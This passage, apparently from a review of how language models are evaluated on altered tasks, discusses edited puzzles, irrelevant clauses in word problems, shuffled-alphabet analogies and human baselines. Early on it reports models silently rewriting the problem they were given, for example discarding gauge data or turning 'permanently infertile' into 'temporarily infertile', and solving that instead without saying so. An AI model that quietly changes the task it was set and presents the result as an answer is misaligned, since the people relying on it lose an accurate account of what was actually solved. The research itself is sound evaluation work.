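All nine models in this comparison did better in the new football setting than on the edited puzzle. GPT-4o regained 19 of the 25 points it had lost, so most of its drop came from the puzzle's resemblance to a famous one, not from an inability to follow the simpler logic. Malek and colleagues attribute the failures to memorization of the originals. But the scores would be the same if the models had instead taken the edit for a mistake and answered the original puzzle, since the football version has no famous original for them to restore.

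On the chameleon puzzle, o1's written solution used the new numbers, so it was not solving the original puzzle. It then applied the algebraic argument that solves the original and concluded, correctly, that all the chameleons could turn maroon. But the argument shows only that maroon is the one color not ruled out, and o1 never found the simple pairing that proves maroon is possible. It appears to have applied a familiar method by default. In other cases, models gave the original solution almost unchanged. Malek and colleagues counted 31 such wrong answers out of 97 for GPT-4o and 22 for o1, and those could come from either recall or repair.

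Sometimes a model explicitly corrects the instructions. Jang and colleagues describe a puzzle explicitly labeled as not being a Tower of Hanoi problem, the classic exercise of moving disks between pegs. A model treated the label as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In another puzzle, the model changed a "permanently infertile" pair of rabbits to "temporarily infertile" to recover the well-known problem of multiplying rabbits. The first correction is defensible, because a puzzle that resembles the Tower of Hanoi but is labeled as something else is confusing. The second is much less so, because "permanently infertile" is unlikely to be a mistake.

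Recent models can still repair a flawed problem without saying so. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 sometimes set aside gauge data in an impossible problem and solved what remained.

### Details that seem to matter

A prompt can also mislead by including irrelevant details. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on listeners assuming that speakers are cooperative, and one of his maxims was to be relevant. In his example, a driver who has run out of petrol hears that there is a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is probably open and sells petrol, because otherwise mentioning it would be pointless. School word problems strengthen this expectation, since they seldom contain a number that the solver doesn't need.

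Mirzadeh and colleagues deliberately broke the expectation in GSM-NoOp by adding an irrelevant clause to the questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 percent on the standard questions to 63.1 percent, and o1-preview's from 92.7 to 77.4. The researchers concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding what they mean.

Like the other GSM-Symbolic questions, these are not strictly counterfactual variants, and here even the expected answer stays the same. But the inference from the drop in scores still assumes that a competent solver would read the prompt as the tester meant it. How well that assumption holds depends on the question. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered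 185. The word "but" hints at an exception, yet small kiwis still count toward the total, so subtracting them is hard to defend as a reasonable reading.

Another question asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The expected answer is $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini answered $39, the difference in cost between the loaves and muffins left after the donation. An "if" clause in a question normally affects the answer, so $39 is at least as natural an answer as $60.

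Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving*, measured how much the clause's apparent meaning contributes. The original GSM-NoOp questions were never released, so Qu and Gomes wrote their own, with distracting clauses that Claude Opus 4.7 proposed and a person selected. They also wrote neutral clauses of matching length, some with the same number as the distracting clause and some with no number. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent with step-by-step reasoning.

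| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 85.9 |
| Neutral, no number | 94.1 | 85.6 |
| Neutral, same number | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| Seemingly relevant, same number | 78.0 | 55.6 |

Llama's score fell by about 1 point because of the extra text, about 4 more because of the stray number, and a further 12 because the clause seemed relevant. This last effect made up about 70 percent of Llama's drop and about 75 percent of Gemma's. The pattern would be expected both from a reader who assumes that every detail matters, particularly as Qu and Gomes chose clauses plausible enough to distract, and from a model that multiplies whenever it sees the word "discount".

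They then traced Llama's failures to the stage at which it plans which operations to use. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads (components that pass information between words) corrected 51 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 19 percent for a similar number of heads chosen at random from other layers. The model was therefore choosing the wrong operations rather than miscalculating. A reader who thought the donated loaves should be left out would also choose the wrong operations.

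### Auditing the irrelevant clauses

A replication in March 2026 tried to remove the clauses that a reasonable solver might use. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause for each of 1,000 questions, and 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. On the unfiltered questions, scores fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 questions that passed the filter, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

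Some of the rejected clauses were plainly unfair. In one, officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's shots and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. Ignoring this gives the wrong total for the player, even if that total matches the answer key. Nobody can check how many of the original clauses had such faults without seeing them, and clauses written by Claude may be better or worse than Apple's.

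The small number of questions is a lesser problem. For a model that is right 95 percent of the time, the margin of error on 117 questions is about 4 points either way, and somewhat more because many questions share a template. That could hide a small drop, but not a 30-point one. A second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36 percent of the clauses, compared with the first auditor's 12 percent, and the drops disappeared on that larger set too. But the two auditors agreed only weakly about which clauses were irrelevant, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

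The choice of auditor is harder to correct for. A model may call a clause ambiguous because the clause tends to mislead models. The clauses that pass would then be easy for models even if the rejected ones were clear. GPT-5.5 rejected a remark that some goods had been on sale for €12 "last month", but passed one that a worker had taken three unpaid days off in February, before the period in question. Both mention a past fact that the question doesn't ask about, and a careful person would ignore both. So the replication shows that models can ignore some irrelevant details, and that many of the details in such tests are open to dispute. To find out how much of the drop comes from flawed questions, people would have to judge the clauses without seeing the models' answers.

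One of Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiments counts against the charitable explanation. They put eight solved problems before the question, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. A cooperative reader should learn from these that extra details don't matter. But Llama-3-8B's score stayed the same, and Phi-3's fell slightly. For at least these two small models, the assumption that every detail is relevant can't fully explain the errors.

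### Prompts that suit the default task

The prompt in the main GSM-NoOp test included eight solved problems from GSM8K, where solvers normally use every number. These examples suited ordinary questions better than questions with irrelevant clauses. A prompt developed for the default task can therefore put models at a disadvantage on the altered version, even though both versions receive the same prompt.

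The format also affects how large a drop appears. When Qu and Gomes told Llama-3.3-70B to answer without showing its reasoning, it scored 24.1 percent on the standard questions and 14.0 percent with the distracting clauses. That is a drop of 10 points, compared with 17 when the model reasoned step by step. But the model lost 42 percent of its correct answers without step-by-step reasoning and only 18 percent with it, so which format made it more fragile depends on whether the drop is measured in points or as a share of correct answers. The re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic likewise found drops that appeared in some formats but not others.

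A single phrase in a prompt can lower a model's score. "Let's think step by step" helped in most of Wu and colleagues' tests, but it lowered PaLM-2's scores on addition in bases 10 and 16, and GPT-4's scores on chords for normally tuned instruments. They suggest that the phrase may lead a model to treat the task as harder than it is. Another explanation they suggest is memorization, since a model that has memorized only the answer may make mistakes when it has to spell out the steps.

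One experiment tested how far a better prompt could close the gap in addition by giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples. The examples removed most of the drop in base 9, but substantial gaps remained in bases 11 and 16. A single example lowered the scores in those two bases, possibly because they use letters as digits.

Worked examples show that the tester really wants base 9, but they also demonstrate how to carry at nine, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each. GPT-4 had already done well on the comprehension check, which suggests that the demonstration mattered more. Testing a prompt that emphasized base 9 without showing any carrying would help separate the two effects.

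Wu and colleagues accept that some other prompt might eliminate the gap, and that no one can ever rule this out. They think it unlikely, because the gaps were so consistent across tasks. We can still learn something from their results, just as we can from a school exam even though a student might have done better with different wording. Their appeal to consistency is less convincing, because the altered prompts all required the model to give up an assumption that nearly everyone makes. A tester can reasonably put as much effort into the altered prompt as into the default one.

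### Making the request harder to misread

One precaution is to write the altered rule in several ways and report the score for each. If wordings that mean the same thing to a careful person give scores 30 points apart, the lowest score is a poor measure of what the model can do. The default task should get the same number of wordings, and the tester should choose between wordings using separate practice items. Whenever a model gave an unintended but logically valid answer to one of the 149 variations on classic puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) revised the puzzle to exclude that answer. They also rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variations to narrow the range of possible answers, for instance by offering three options.

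Giving a reason for the odd rule also helps. "What is 45 + 27 in base 9?" could be a stray exercise, but a story about traders who count in nines makes it clear that the base matters. The reason shouldn't hint at the method, because that would make the altered task easier as well as clearer.

The most direct control is to warn the model that the question resembles a well-known one and that the familiar answer may be wrong. The default items need the same warning, because it could also make a model reject a familiar answer that is right. If the warning restores the score, the model could do the altered task, and the drop came from how it interpreted the request. If the score stays low, an odd prompt is less likely to be the cause, but extra difficulty or a missing side skill still could be. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that more structured prompts reliably improved scores on the altered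 puzzles but did not raise them to the level of the originals.

A model that suspects a mistake also needs a way to report it, such as an option to reply that the question seems inconsistent. Testers should add this option separately from the warning. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, the version with a warning changed both the instruction and the field where the model reports its status, so separating the two effects required further tests on five models.

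## The dispute over letter-string analogies with shuffled alphabets

Researchers have applied most of the controls described so far to letter-string analogies. In these puzzles, the solver sees a change to one string of letters and has to make the same change to another. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter in the example moved one place along the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these puzzles in the 1980s as a simple setting for studying analogy.

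The puzzles have no single right answer. Someone could answer i j k e, following the rule "replace the last letter with e", which also fits the example. Researchers usually count only i j k m as correct, since most people prefer it and the rule behind it is more abstract.

### From the usual alphabet to a shuffled one

The dispute began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; journal version 2023), in which Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave letter-string puzzles built from six kinds of change to 57 undergraduates and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

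| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e |
| Successor (move the last letter forward) | a b c d → a b c e |
| Predecessor (move the first letter back) | b c d e → a c d e |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d → a b c d |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e |

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 outscored the average student on most types of problem, including letter strings. They concluded that it had a general ability to reason by analogy without training on the task. But when de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the experiment with an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, it did not beat the students on the letter-string puzzles.

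Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, raised a different objection. Many web pages discuss letter-string puzzles, so GPT-3 might have seen similar ones in training, as Webb and colleagues had acknowledged during peer review. Hodel and West therefore shuffled the alphabet and printed the new order in the prompt (shown here without spaces):

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

Suppose a shuffled alphabet puts n right after t and s right after c. If b f z t becomes b f z n, the rule is to move the last letter forward one place, so p d i c becomes p d i s. A solver who found the right rule but applied it in the usual alphabet would answer p d i d.

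Hodel and West also widened the step from one place to two, so that q a h v becomes q a h m, because m is two places after v in the shuffled alphabet, and k w b f becomes k w b t. With the shuffled alphabet and the wider step, GPT-3 scored below 10 percent on four of the six kinds of change. It did about as well as before only at removing a repeated letter and sorting, and Hodel and West pointed out that neither requires a letter that isn't already in the string.

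Hodel and West showed GPT-3's scores to Webb before testing any people, and he expected people to find the altered puzzles much harder too. But the 121 students they then tested did about as well on the altered puzzles as on the originals. Hodel and West concluded that GPT-3's success on the usual puzzles came from its training data.

But their comprehension check was weak. They gave GPT-3 the same puzzles with only one of the changes, such as the shuffled alphabet with a step of one, instead of asking a simpler question. GPT-3 kept at least 30 percent of its original accuracy on every kind of change except predecessor, so they concluded that it could process a shuffled alphabet. But a model that loses up to 70 percent of its accuracy when the alphabet changes may often have missed the new order.

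### More alphabets and a better check

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, ran a more systematic version. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, with seven shuffles for each number, and kept the step at one. They also made two alphabets of ten symbols each. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 attempted 420 puzzles for the usual alphabet and 420 for each degree of shuffling. The prompt called the alphabet "fictional" even when the letters were in their usual order, so that word can't explain any difference in scores between alphabets.

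Lewis and Mitchell recruited 136 people online, excluded two who failed attention checks, and gave the rest 14 puzzles each. Across all the alphabets, people answered 75 percent correctly, GPT-3 49 percent, GPT-4 45 percent and GPT-3.5 35 percent. These averages include the usual alphabet, so the 30-point gap between people and GPT-4 doesn't measure how much GPT-4's accuracy fell when the alphabet changed. The scores for each alphabet show that the models got worse once the alphabet was shuffled and much worse again with symbols, while people did about equally well however many letters had moved.

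The drop in scores from letters to symbols should be interpreted with some caution, because there were only 40 symbol puzzles and they included only successor and predecessor changes. A harder mix of puzzles could explain part of the drop, but people's scores hardly changed on the same mix.

For the comprehension check, the researchers printed an alphabet and asked which letter came before or after a given one. They separately scored the pairs of neighbors in which the shuffle had moved at least one letter. This avoids the fault in Wu and colleagues' base-9 check, where half of the questions had the same answer under both rules. The table shows the scores, in percent, on pairs with a moved letter.

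| Question | Model | 2 letters moved | 5 moved | 10 moved | 20 moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | GPT-3 | 82 | 76 | 85 | 84 | 100 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 89 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 94 |
| | GPT-4 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Previous letter | GPT-3.5 | 49 | 72 | 92 | 87 | 94 |
| | GPT-4 | 93 | 97 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

GPT-3.5's score of 49 percent comes from only 28 pairs. It did worst when the alphabet was nearly normal and much better when 10 or 20 letters had moved. An alphabet with two letters out of place looks like the usual one, so GPT-3.5 may have answered as if it were. It scored 94 percent with symbols, which have no usual order.

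GPT-4 almost always identified the next letter correctly, so misreading the new alphabet can explain very little of its drop in score. All three models also scored at least 94 percent on the symbol checks, although they did worst on the puzzles that used symbols.

Lewis and Mitchell then sorted samples of wrong answers by hand, about 160 from each of two models and 184 from people. The examples in the table are wrong answers to the puzzle that opened this section.

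| Type of error | Example | GPT-3 (%) | GPT-4 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows another rule that fits the example | i j k e | 6 | 22 | 39 |
| Applies a rule that doesn't fit | i j k l m | 31 | 33 | 15 |
| Related to the string, but no clear rule | i j k q | 55 | 43 | 34 |
| Unrelated to the string | z y x b | 8 | 3 | 13 |

Many of the people's mistakes were thus defensible answers. Would the gap disappear if the researchers had accepted them? About 25 percent of people's answers were wrong, and 39 percent of those followed a valid rule, which would add roughly 10 points to their score. The same calculation adds 12 points for GPT-4. People would then be at about 85 percent and GPT-4 at 57, so the gap would shrink by only 2 or 3 points. (This is approximate, because the samples took equal numbers of errors from each kind of puzzle where they could.)

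The models misapplied some rules by using the usual alphabet instead of the printed one. The published categories don't count these default-rule answers separately, so they don't show how often a model that passed the check went back to the familiar order. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' success on ordinary puzzles might come more from similar sequences in their training data than from abstract analogy.

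### The reply: a failure to count

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that solving a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet requires working out each letter's position in the list, and that language models are bad at counting. The low scores might therefore reflect difficulty with counting rather than an inability to see analogies.

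They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer programs. The model generally used a program to look up the letters' positions, although nobody had told it to use one or mentioned positions. For the puzzle in which q a h v becomes q a h m, it found the positions 12, 13, 14 and 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14 and 17 for the second, counting from 0. It concluded that the last letter moves forward two places and applied this to k w b f.

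| Version of GPT-4 | Result on the shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|
| Answering without code | 21.7% |
| Reasoning step by step, without code | Somewhat better, but clearly below people |
| Able to run code | About the same as people |
| Able to run code, but told not to | 22.5% |

The last row is a control, because the version with code might have come with hidden instructions that helped it in some other way. When the researchers told it not to run any code, it did no better than ordinary GPT-4. Hodel and West had put their puzzles online before the model's training data ended, so the researchers also checked whether it could have seen them. The model with code did equally well on a second, unpublished shuffled alphabet. An older version of GPT-4, whose training data ended before the puzzles appeared, did about as badly without code as the newer one.

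In a further test, GPT-4 had to give the distance between two letters in the shuffled alphabet. The correct answers ranged from two places back to two places forward, and GPT-4 was right only 10.8 percent of the time.

Webb and colleagues compared the problem to testing young children or animals, where a test may demand skills besides the one of interest. Psychologists call these extra requirements auxiliary task demands. Hu and Frank (2024) had already raised the same concern about language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Such demands are a general reason to distrust a low score, but to attribute a particular drop to them, a researcher has to show that the model lacks the extra skill, that the altered task requires it more than the default task does, and that supplying it restores the score. Webb and colleagues provided some evidence on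 each point.

### Naming the next letter and measuring a step

GPT-4 could name the next letter almost every time but could seldom say how far apart two letters were. These results are compatible because a model naming the letter after t only has to find t in the printed list and copy what follows it, which language models do well. To measure the distance from v to m, it has to find both letters and count the places between them.

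The puzzle also requires the solver to work out a relation that the check supplies. In the check, the solver is given the relation ("next") and has to name a letter. In the puzzle, the solver sees t and n, has to notice that one follows the other, and then has to find the letter after c. A perfect score on the check therefore shows only that the solver can do the second step.

Results for a later model fit this distinction. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, asked models for the letter one or two places before or after a given one in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three. In a separate test, models had to infer the same relations from an example, such as "c changes to e", and apply them to another letter. Every model, including Claude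 3.5, had trouble with steps of two and backward steps in the symbol list. Claude could find the letter when the question stated the relation, but often failed when it had to infer the relation. The evidence is limited because each rule came up only five times.

GPT-4's score of 10.8 percent is harder to interpret than Webb and colleagues allowed. There were at most five possible distances, so a model that guessed among them would have been right at least 20 percent of the time. GPT-4 did worse, which means it was usually giving distances outside the range. It may have miscounted badly, or it may have measured distances in the usual alphabet, where t and n are six places apart. In the shuffled alphabet printed above, 49 pairs of letters are one or two places apart, and only four of them, or 8 percent, have the same distance and direction in the usual alphabet. A model that ignored the shuffle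 would therefore have scored close to 10.8 percent on such pairs. If GPT-4 did that, the test measured a lapse into the default rule more than an inability to count. GPT-4's wrong answers would show which mistake it made.

### Whether code changes the problem

Once a program has replaced the letters with their positions, counting x as 1, the puzzle about b f z t becomes a simple question about ordinary numbers: if 6 7 8 9 changes to 6 7 8 10, what does 21 22 23 24 change to? One could object that the model never solved the altered task and only converted it back into a default one, as a solver might convert a base-9 sum into base 10.

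Webb and colleagues accepted the description but denied that it was a weakness. People also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them as familiar ones, which Webb and colleagues consider the basic role of analogy in problem solving. The model also chose the conversion and wrote the program for it without help, which a system that could only repeat stored answers to letter puzzles would not do. This part of the reply is convincing because, whatever GPT-4 had memorized, the example shows that it found the rule in a new puzzle once it had the letters' positions.

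This defense is in tension with Webb and colleagues' own account of the puzzles. They describe finding the positions as an auxiliary task that supplies the inputs to analogical reasoning, but they also call the conversion re-representation, which means describing the problem in a new way that makes its structure visible. They wrote in their original paper that Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed letter-string puzzles with particular emphasis on re-representation. If so, a model that can't re-represent the letters by itself lacks part of the ability being tested. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, interprets Lewis and Mitchell's results this way, as trouble with retrieval, abstraction and re-representation.

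The tension eases if we separate choosing a new description from applying it. GPT-4 chose to describe the letters by their positions, and the program looked up those positions. On that reading, the model supplied the part of re-representation that matters for analogy. This reading is reasonable, but it covers GPT-4 with a program and doesn't show what GPT-4 does when it answers alone.

### Puzzles that need no counting

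Lewis and Mitchell answered the reply in a longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), published in a journal in 2025. They argued that a solver needs only to understand what "next" means in the given alphabet, and can solve the puzzle about b f z t without knowing that b is the 6th letter and p the 21st. They added that counting goes against the spirit of the puzzles, because Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of them.

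The first point is correct, since even a step of two only requires finding the letter after next. The second point is about what the puzzles ought to test. Even if solving them doesn't require counting, GPT-4 could still have failed because it tried to count or because it couldn't count.

Their own data are more of a problem for the counting explanation. Their simple puzzles all used a step of one, which requires no counting, and GPT-4 was almost perfect at giving the next or previous letter. Its accuracy on the puzzles still fell as the alphabet changed. To explain these failures, Webb and colleagues would have to broaden "counting" to include noticing that two letters are neighbors. That may well be what GPT-4 found hard, but it is close to the ability that Lewis and Mitchell set out to test. Much of the disagreement is about whether noticing a relation between two letters comes before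 analogical reasoning or is the first part of it.

For GPT-4 with code, the reply's 2024 preprint reports errors by kind of change. There were ten puzzles of each kind for each step size.

| Kind of change | Wrong out of 10, step of one | Wrong out of 10, step of two |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 0 | 9 |
| Successor | 0 | 1 |
| Predecessor | 2 | 2 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 1 | 1 |
| Fix the sequence | 10 | 10 |
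| Sort | 7 | 7 |

GPT-4 got 19 of 20 right in the successor row, across both step sizes, which supports the counting explanation. The 9 in the first row also supports it. In those nine puzzles, GPT-4 assumed the step was one instead of using code to measure it, while in the tenth it measured the step and got the answer right. This is close to a natural experiment on the side skill, though with only ten puzzles.

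The last two rows show that code did not help everywhere. GPT-4 failed all 20 puzzles that required fixing a sequence, and Lewis and Mitchell noted that positions are less useful there and in sorting. But 16 of those 20 answers followed a different rule that fits the example, such as putting a particular letter in a particular place. People make the same kind of choice. These errors reflect the scoring more than GPT-4's ability to count or make analogies.

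GPT-4 with code solved 70 of the 120 puzzles, or 58 percent. The margin of error is about 9 points either way, so its performance could still differ moderately from people's, even if the two are "about the same." The preprint's comparison was also uneven, because ordinary GPT-4 could give only its answer, while GPT-4 with code could write out its reasoning at length. The published version mostly fixed this imbalance by adding the step-by-step test and the control without code.

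Results from other models give the counting explanation mixed support. In Stevenson and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1 405B did badly with the symbol list both on the puzzles and when naming nearby symbols, as expected if it failed the puzzles because it lacked that skill. GPT-4o named nearby letters well in both the Latin and Greek alphabets, but its puzzle score fell from 85 percent in Latin to 63 percent in Greek. Claude 3.5's score fell from 68 percent in Latin to 46 percent with symbols, although it did not share Llama's trouble naming nearby symbols. The researchers concluded that difficulty naming nearby letters or symbols explains some of the failures, mainly those with a step of two, but not the drop as a whole. They limited every response to ten tokens, so none of the models could write out their reasoning before answering.

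Steps backward can be hard even in the usual alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, on puzzles such as b c d becoming a c d. After two examples, both models got most steps forward right. On steps backward, Gemma always copied the unchanged last letter but got the changed letter right only 23.6 percent of the time. A low score on backward-step puzzles in a shuffled alphabet is therefore partly due to a weakness that the shuffle didn't cause. Only a comparison with the same kind of puzzle in the usual alphabet can separate that weakness from the effect of the shuffle.

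### What people had to work with

Webb and colleagues acknowledged that people needed no program to solve these problems. But the alphabet stayed on the screen while people worked, so they could look back at it or run a finger along it. GPT-4 also had the alphabet in its prompt, but when it had to answer at once, it couldn't write down intermediate results. Step-by-step reasoning is the closest equivalent to what people could do, and it is a fairer comparison than running code, which counts without error. When GPT-4 could reason step by step, it improved but still did clearly worse than people. It may have counted unreliably even in writing, which is how Webb and colleagues explained the result.

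The flat human scores show that shuffling the alphabet doesn't make the simple puzzles much harder for people, but they can't rule out that the model lacks a side skill. Anyone who can read can find a letter in a list and see what stands two places away, so human scores will look the same whether or not the puzzle depends on that skill. Hodel and West used their human scores to confirm that the altered puzzles were reasonable. They declined to treat the comparison as evidence for or against reasoning in GPT-3, noting that adults would also outscore children, who can certainly reason.

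The flat scores also depend on the kind of puzzle. Webb and colleagues tested 99 participants with a step of one and 97 with a step of two, and participants did significantly worse with the wider step. In their longer study, Lewis and Mitchell extended the human sample to 263 people and added puzzles with up to three further complications, such as a doubled, reversed or longer string. In one puzzle with a single complication, for example, a b c d becomes a b c e, so i i j j k k l l should become i i j j k k m m. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over the alphabets.

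| Added complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 49 | 45 |
| One | 36 | 33 | 27 |
| Two | 32 | 19 | 22 |
| Three | 26 | 16 | 20 |

A single complication halved people's accuracy, bringing it close to GPT-3's, though GPT-3's average excludes the symbol alphabets. On puzzles with one complication, people's scores also dropped substantially when symbols replaced letters. With three complications, shuffling the alphabet did not lower people's or models' scores much, but those scores were already too low to fall much further.

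## How people perform on altered tasks, and how to compare their drop with a model's

Adding one complication to letter-string puzzles halved people's scores, but nobody concluded that they had memorized the simpler puzzles. We know that people can reason, so we look for another explanation. A human baseline is the scores of people who did the same default and altered items as the model, under stated conditions. It lets a tester apply the same caution to a model's drop.

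If people score as well on the altered items as on the originals, extra difficulty and unclear wording become less likely explanations of a model's drop. If people's scores drop too, the altered items may be harder for any solver, or people may also rely on familiar material. Under either explanation, a lower score is compatible with being able to reason. But unless people dropped because the items were harder, their drop doesn't rule out that the model relied on the familiar version.

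### Where people drop too

People often reason better about one subject than about another with the same logical structure, which psychologists call a content effect. For example, many people accept that if all students read and some people who read write essays, then some students write essays. Far fewer accept that if all students read and some people who read are professors, then some students are professors. Both arguments are invalid, because the readers who write essays or are professors might not include any students.

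Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave newly written problems of this kind to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2. Both groups were more accurate when the logically correct answer agreed with common belief. The most common error was accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable. In an older experiment that they cite, people accepted 90 percent of such arguments, so they were right about only 10 percent, where guessing would have given 50. A tester who saw a model score 10 percent on altered items might well conclude that it was reciting memorized answers, but these people scored that low because they judged the conclusion instead of the argument.

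Content made no detectable difference on an easier task, in which the solver completed "If puddles are bigger than seas, then ..." with one of two comparisons. Content mattered again on the Wason selection task, in which the solver chooses which cards to turn over to test a rule. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, since a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16.

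In Lampinen and colleagues' version, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a guesser would be right one time in six. People as a whole did not do significantly better than chance, and the models generally scored higher. Earlier research had found that even mathematics students and academic mathematicians solve fewer than half of the problems with arbitrary rules. Mathematicians can reason, so failing the arbitrary version doesn't show an inability to reason, though it does suggest that skill with everyday rules transfers poorly, in people as well as in models.

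Expertise can also make a drop larger. In a classic experiment, chess masters and weaker players looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. The masters did far better. Their advantage shrinks when the pieces stand in random places, but it does not disappear. *Biological evolution and human cognition are analogous information processing systems* reports that a later study found no advantage on random boards, but Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled the research and found a moderate correlation between expertise and memory for random material. One explanation is that a few familiar groups of pieces still turn up on a random board by chance.

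*Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* reports how many such groups of pieces, or "chunks", people recalled. Rated players recalled an average of 2.74 chunks from game positions and 1.30 from random ones, while non-players recalled 1.02 and 0.98. The players' advantage shrank by about 80 percent, from 1.72 chunks to 0.32. Their recall dropped more because it started higher. The test measures memory, not reasoning, and it does show that chess skill draws on stored patterns. But a player who has stored thousands of patterns can still work out a move in a position that matches none of them.

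The non-players had no familiar patterns to lose, so their nearly equal scores suggest that random positions are not inherently much harder to remember. This evidence is weak, because someone who recalls only one chunk has little room to do worse. Tests of language models could use the same design. People who don't know the default version would show how much harder the altered one is, and people who know it well would show how much familiarity adds to the drop. The study of altered riddles described earlier included only people who didn't know the default version.

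### Where people hold steady

A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid of numbers with one missing. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5, and 4 5 followed by a blank, the missing number is 6. Other matrices repeat a number, rearrange the same three numbers in each row, or combine the contents of two cells in a third. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had always put the blank in the bottom right corner. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position in one variant and replaced the digits with symbols in another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

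| Solver | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Moving the blank could make a matrix harder. If the top left number is missing from the example above, a solver who reads along the row has to count backward. In a matrix where the third cell of each row combines the other two, a solver looking for the first cell must work out what was added, and may need to check the column too. Judging by their scores, people did not find the problems harder on average. The models' scores fell for every type of matrix, so the few awkward ones can't account for the drop.

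People's apparent improvement of 5.6 points may mean little, because each of the 301 participants saw only one version of the task, and those who had the moved blanks may have been better at matrices. The conditions for people and models also differed. The models were prompted to give only the answer, as briefly as possible, while people had up to about two minutes per problem. And when the blank is in the last corner, the answer is the next item in the text, which is an advantage for a system trained to continue text but not for a person looking at a grid.

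GPT-4 could complete a matrix pattern when the blank came at the end, but was much less reliable when it came earlier. As a comprehension check, Lewis and Mitchell showed it one simple matrix nine times, with the blank in a different position each time. GPT-4 named the position correctly all nine times, and GPT-3.5 did so six times. Recall of stored answers is unlikely to explain GPT-4's drop, since a program had generated the matrices. A procedure that works best when the blank is at the end is a better explanation. GPT-4 had little trouble with symbols, so unfamiliar characters didn't cause the drop here, though they had caused difficulty in the letter-string puzzles.

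Stevenson and colleagues compared models with 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine from one Montessori school in the Netherlands. The adults and children attempted five letter-string puzzles in each of three alphabets: the usual Latin one, the Greek one and a list of symbols. Each model did the set more than 50 times, with the letters shifted along to vary the puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

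| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The children's results are more informative than the adults', because the adults got about nine puzzles in ten right in every alphabet, which could hide a small drop if the puzzles were too easy for them. The children solved only 38 percent of the puzzles with a backward step and about half of those with a step of two, but they did no worse on either kind in a new alphabet. So a solver can understand a task imperfectly and still apply that understanding to unfamiliar symbols.

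Practice may have helped keep the children's scores level. The same rules came up in the same order in each alphabet, so a child who reached the symbols had already seen each rule. The models had the earlier puzzles and their own answers in the prompt, which gave them a similar chance to learn. With so few children, the study could have missed a drop of several points, but it could hardly have missed one as large as GPT-4o's 37-point drop between the Latin letters and the symbols.

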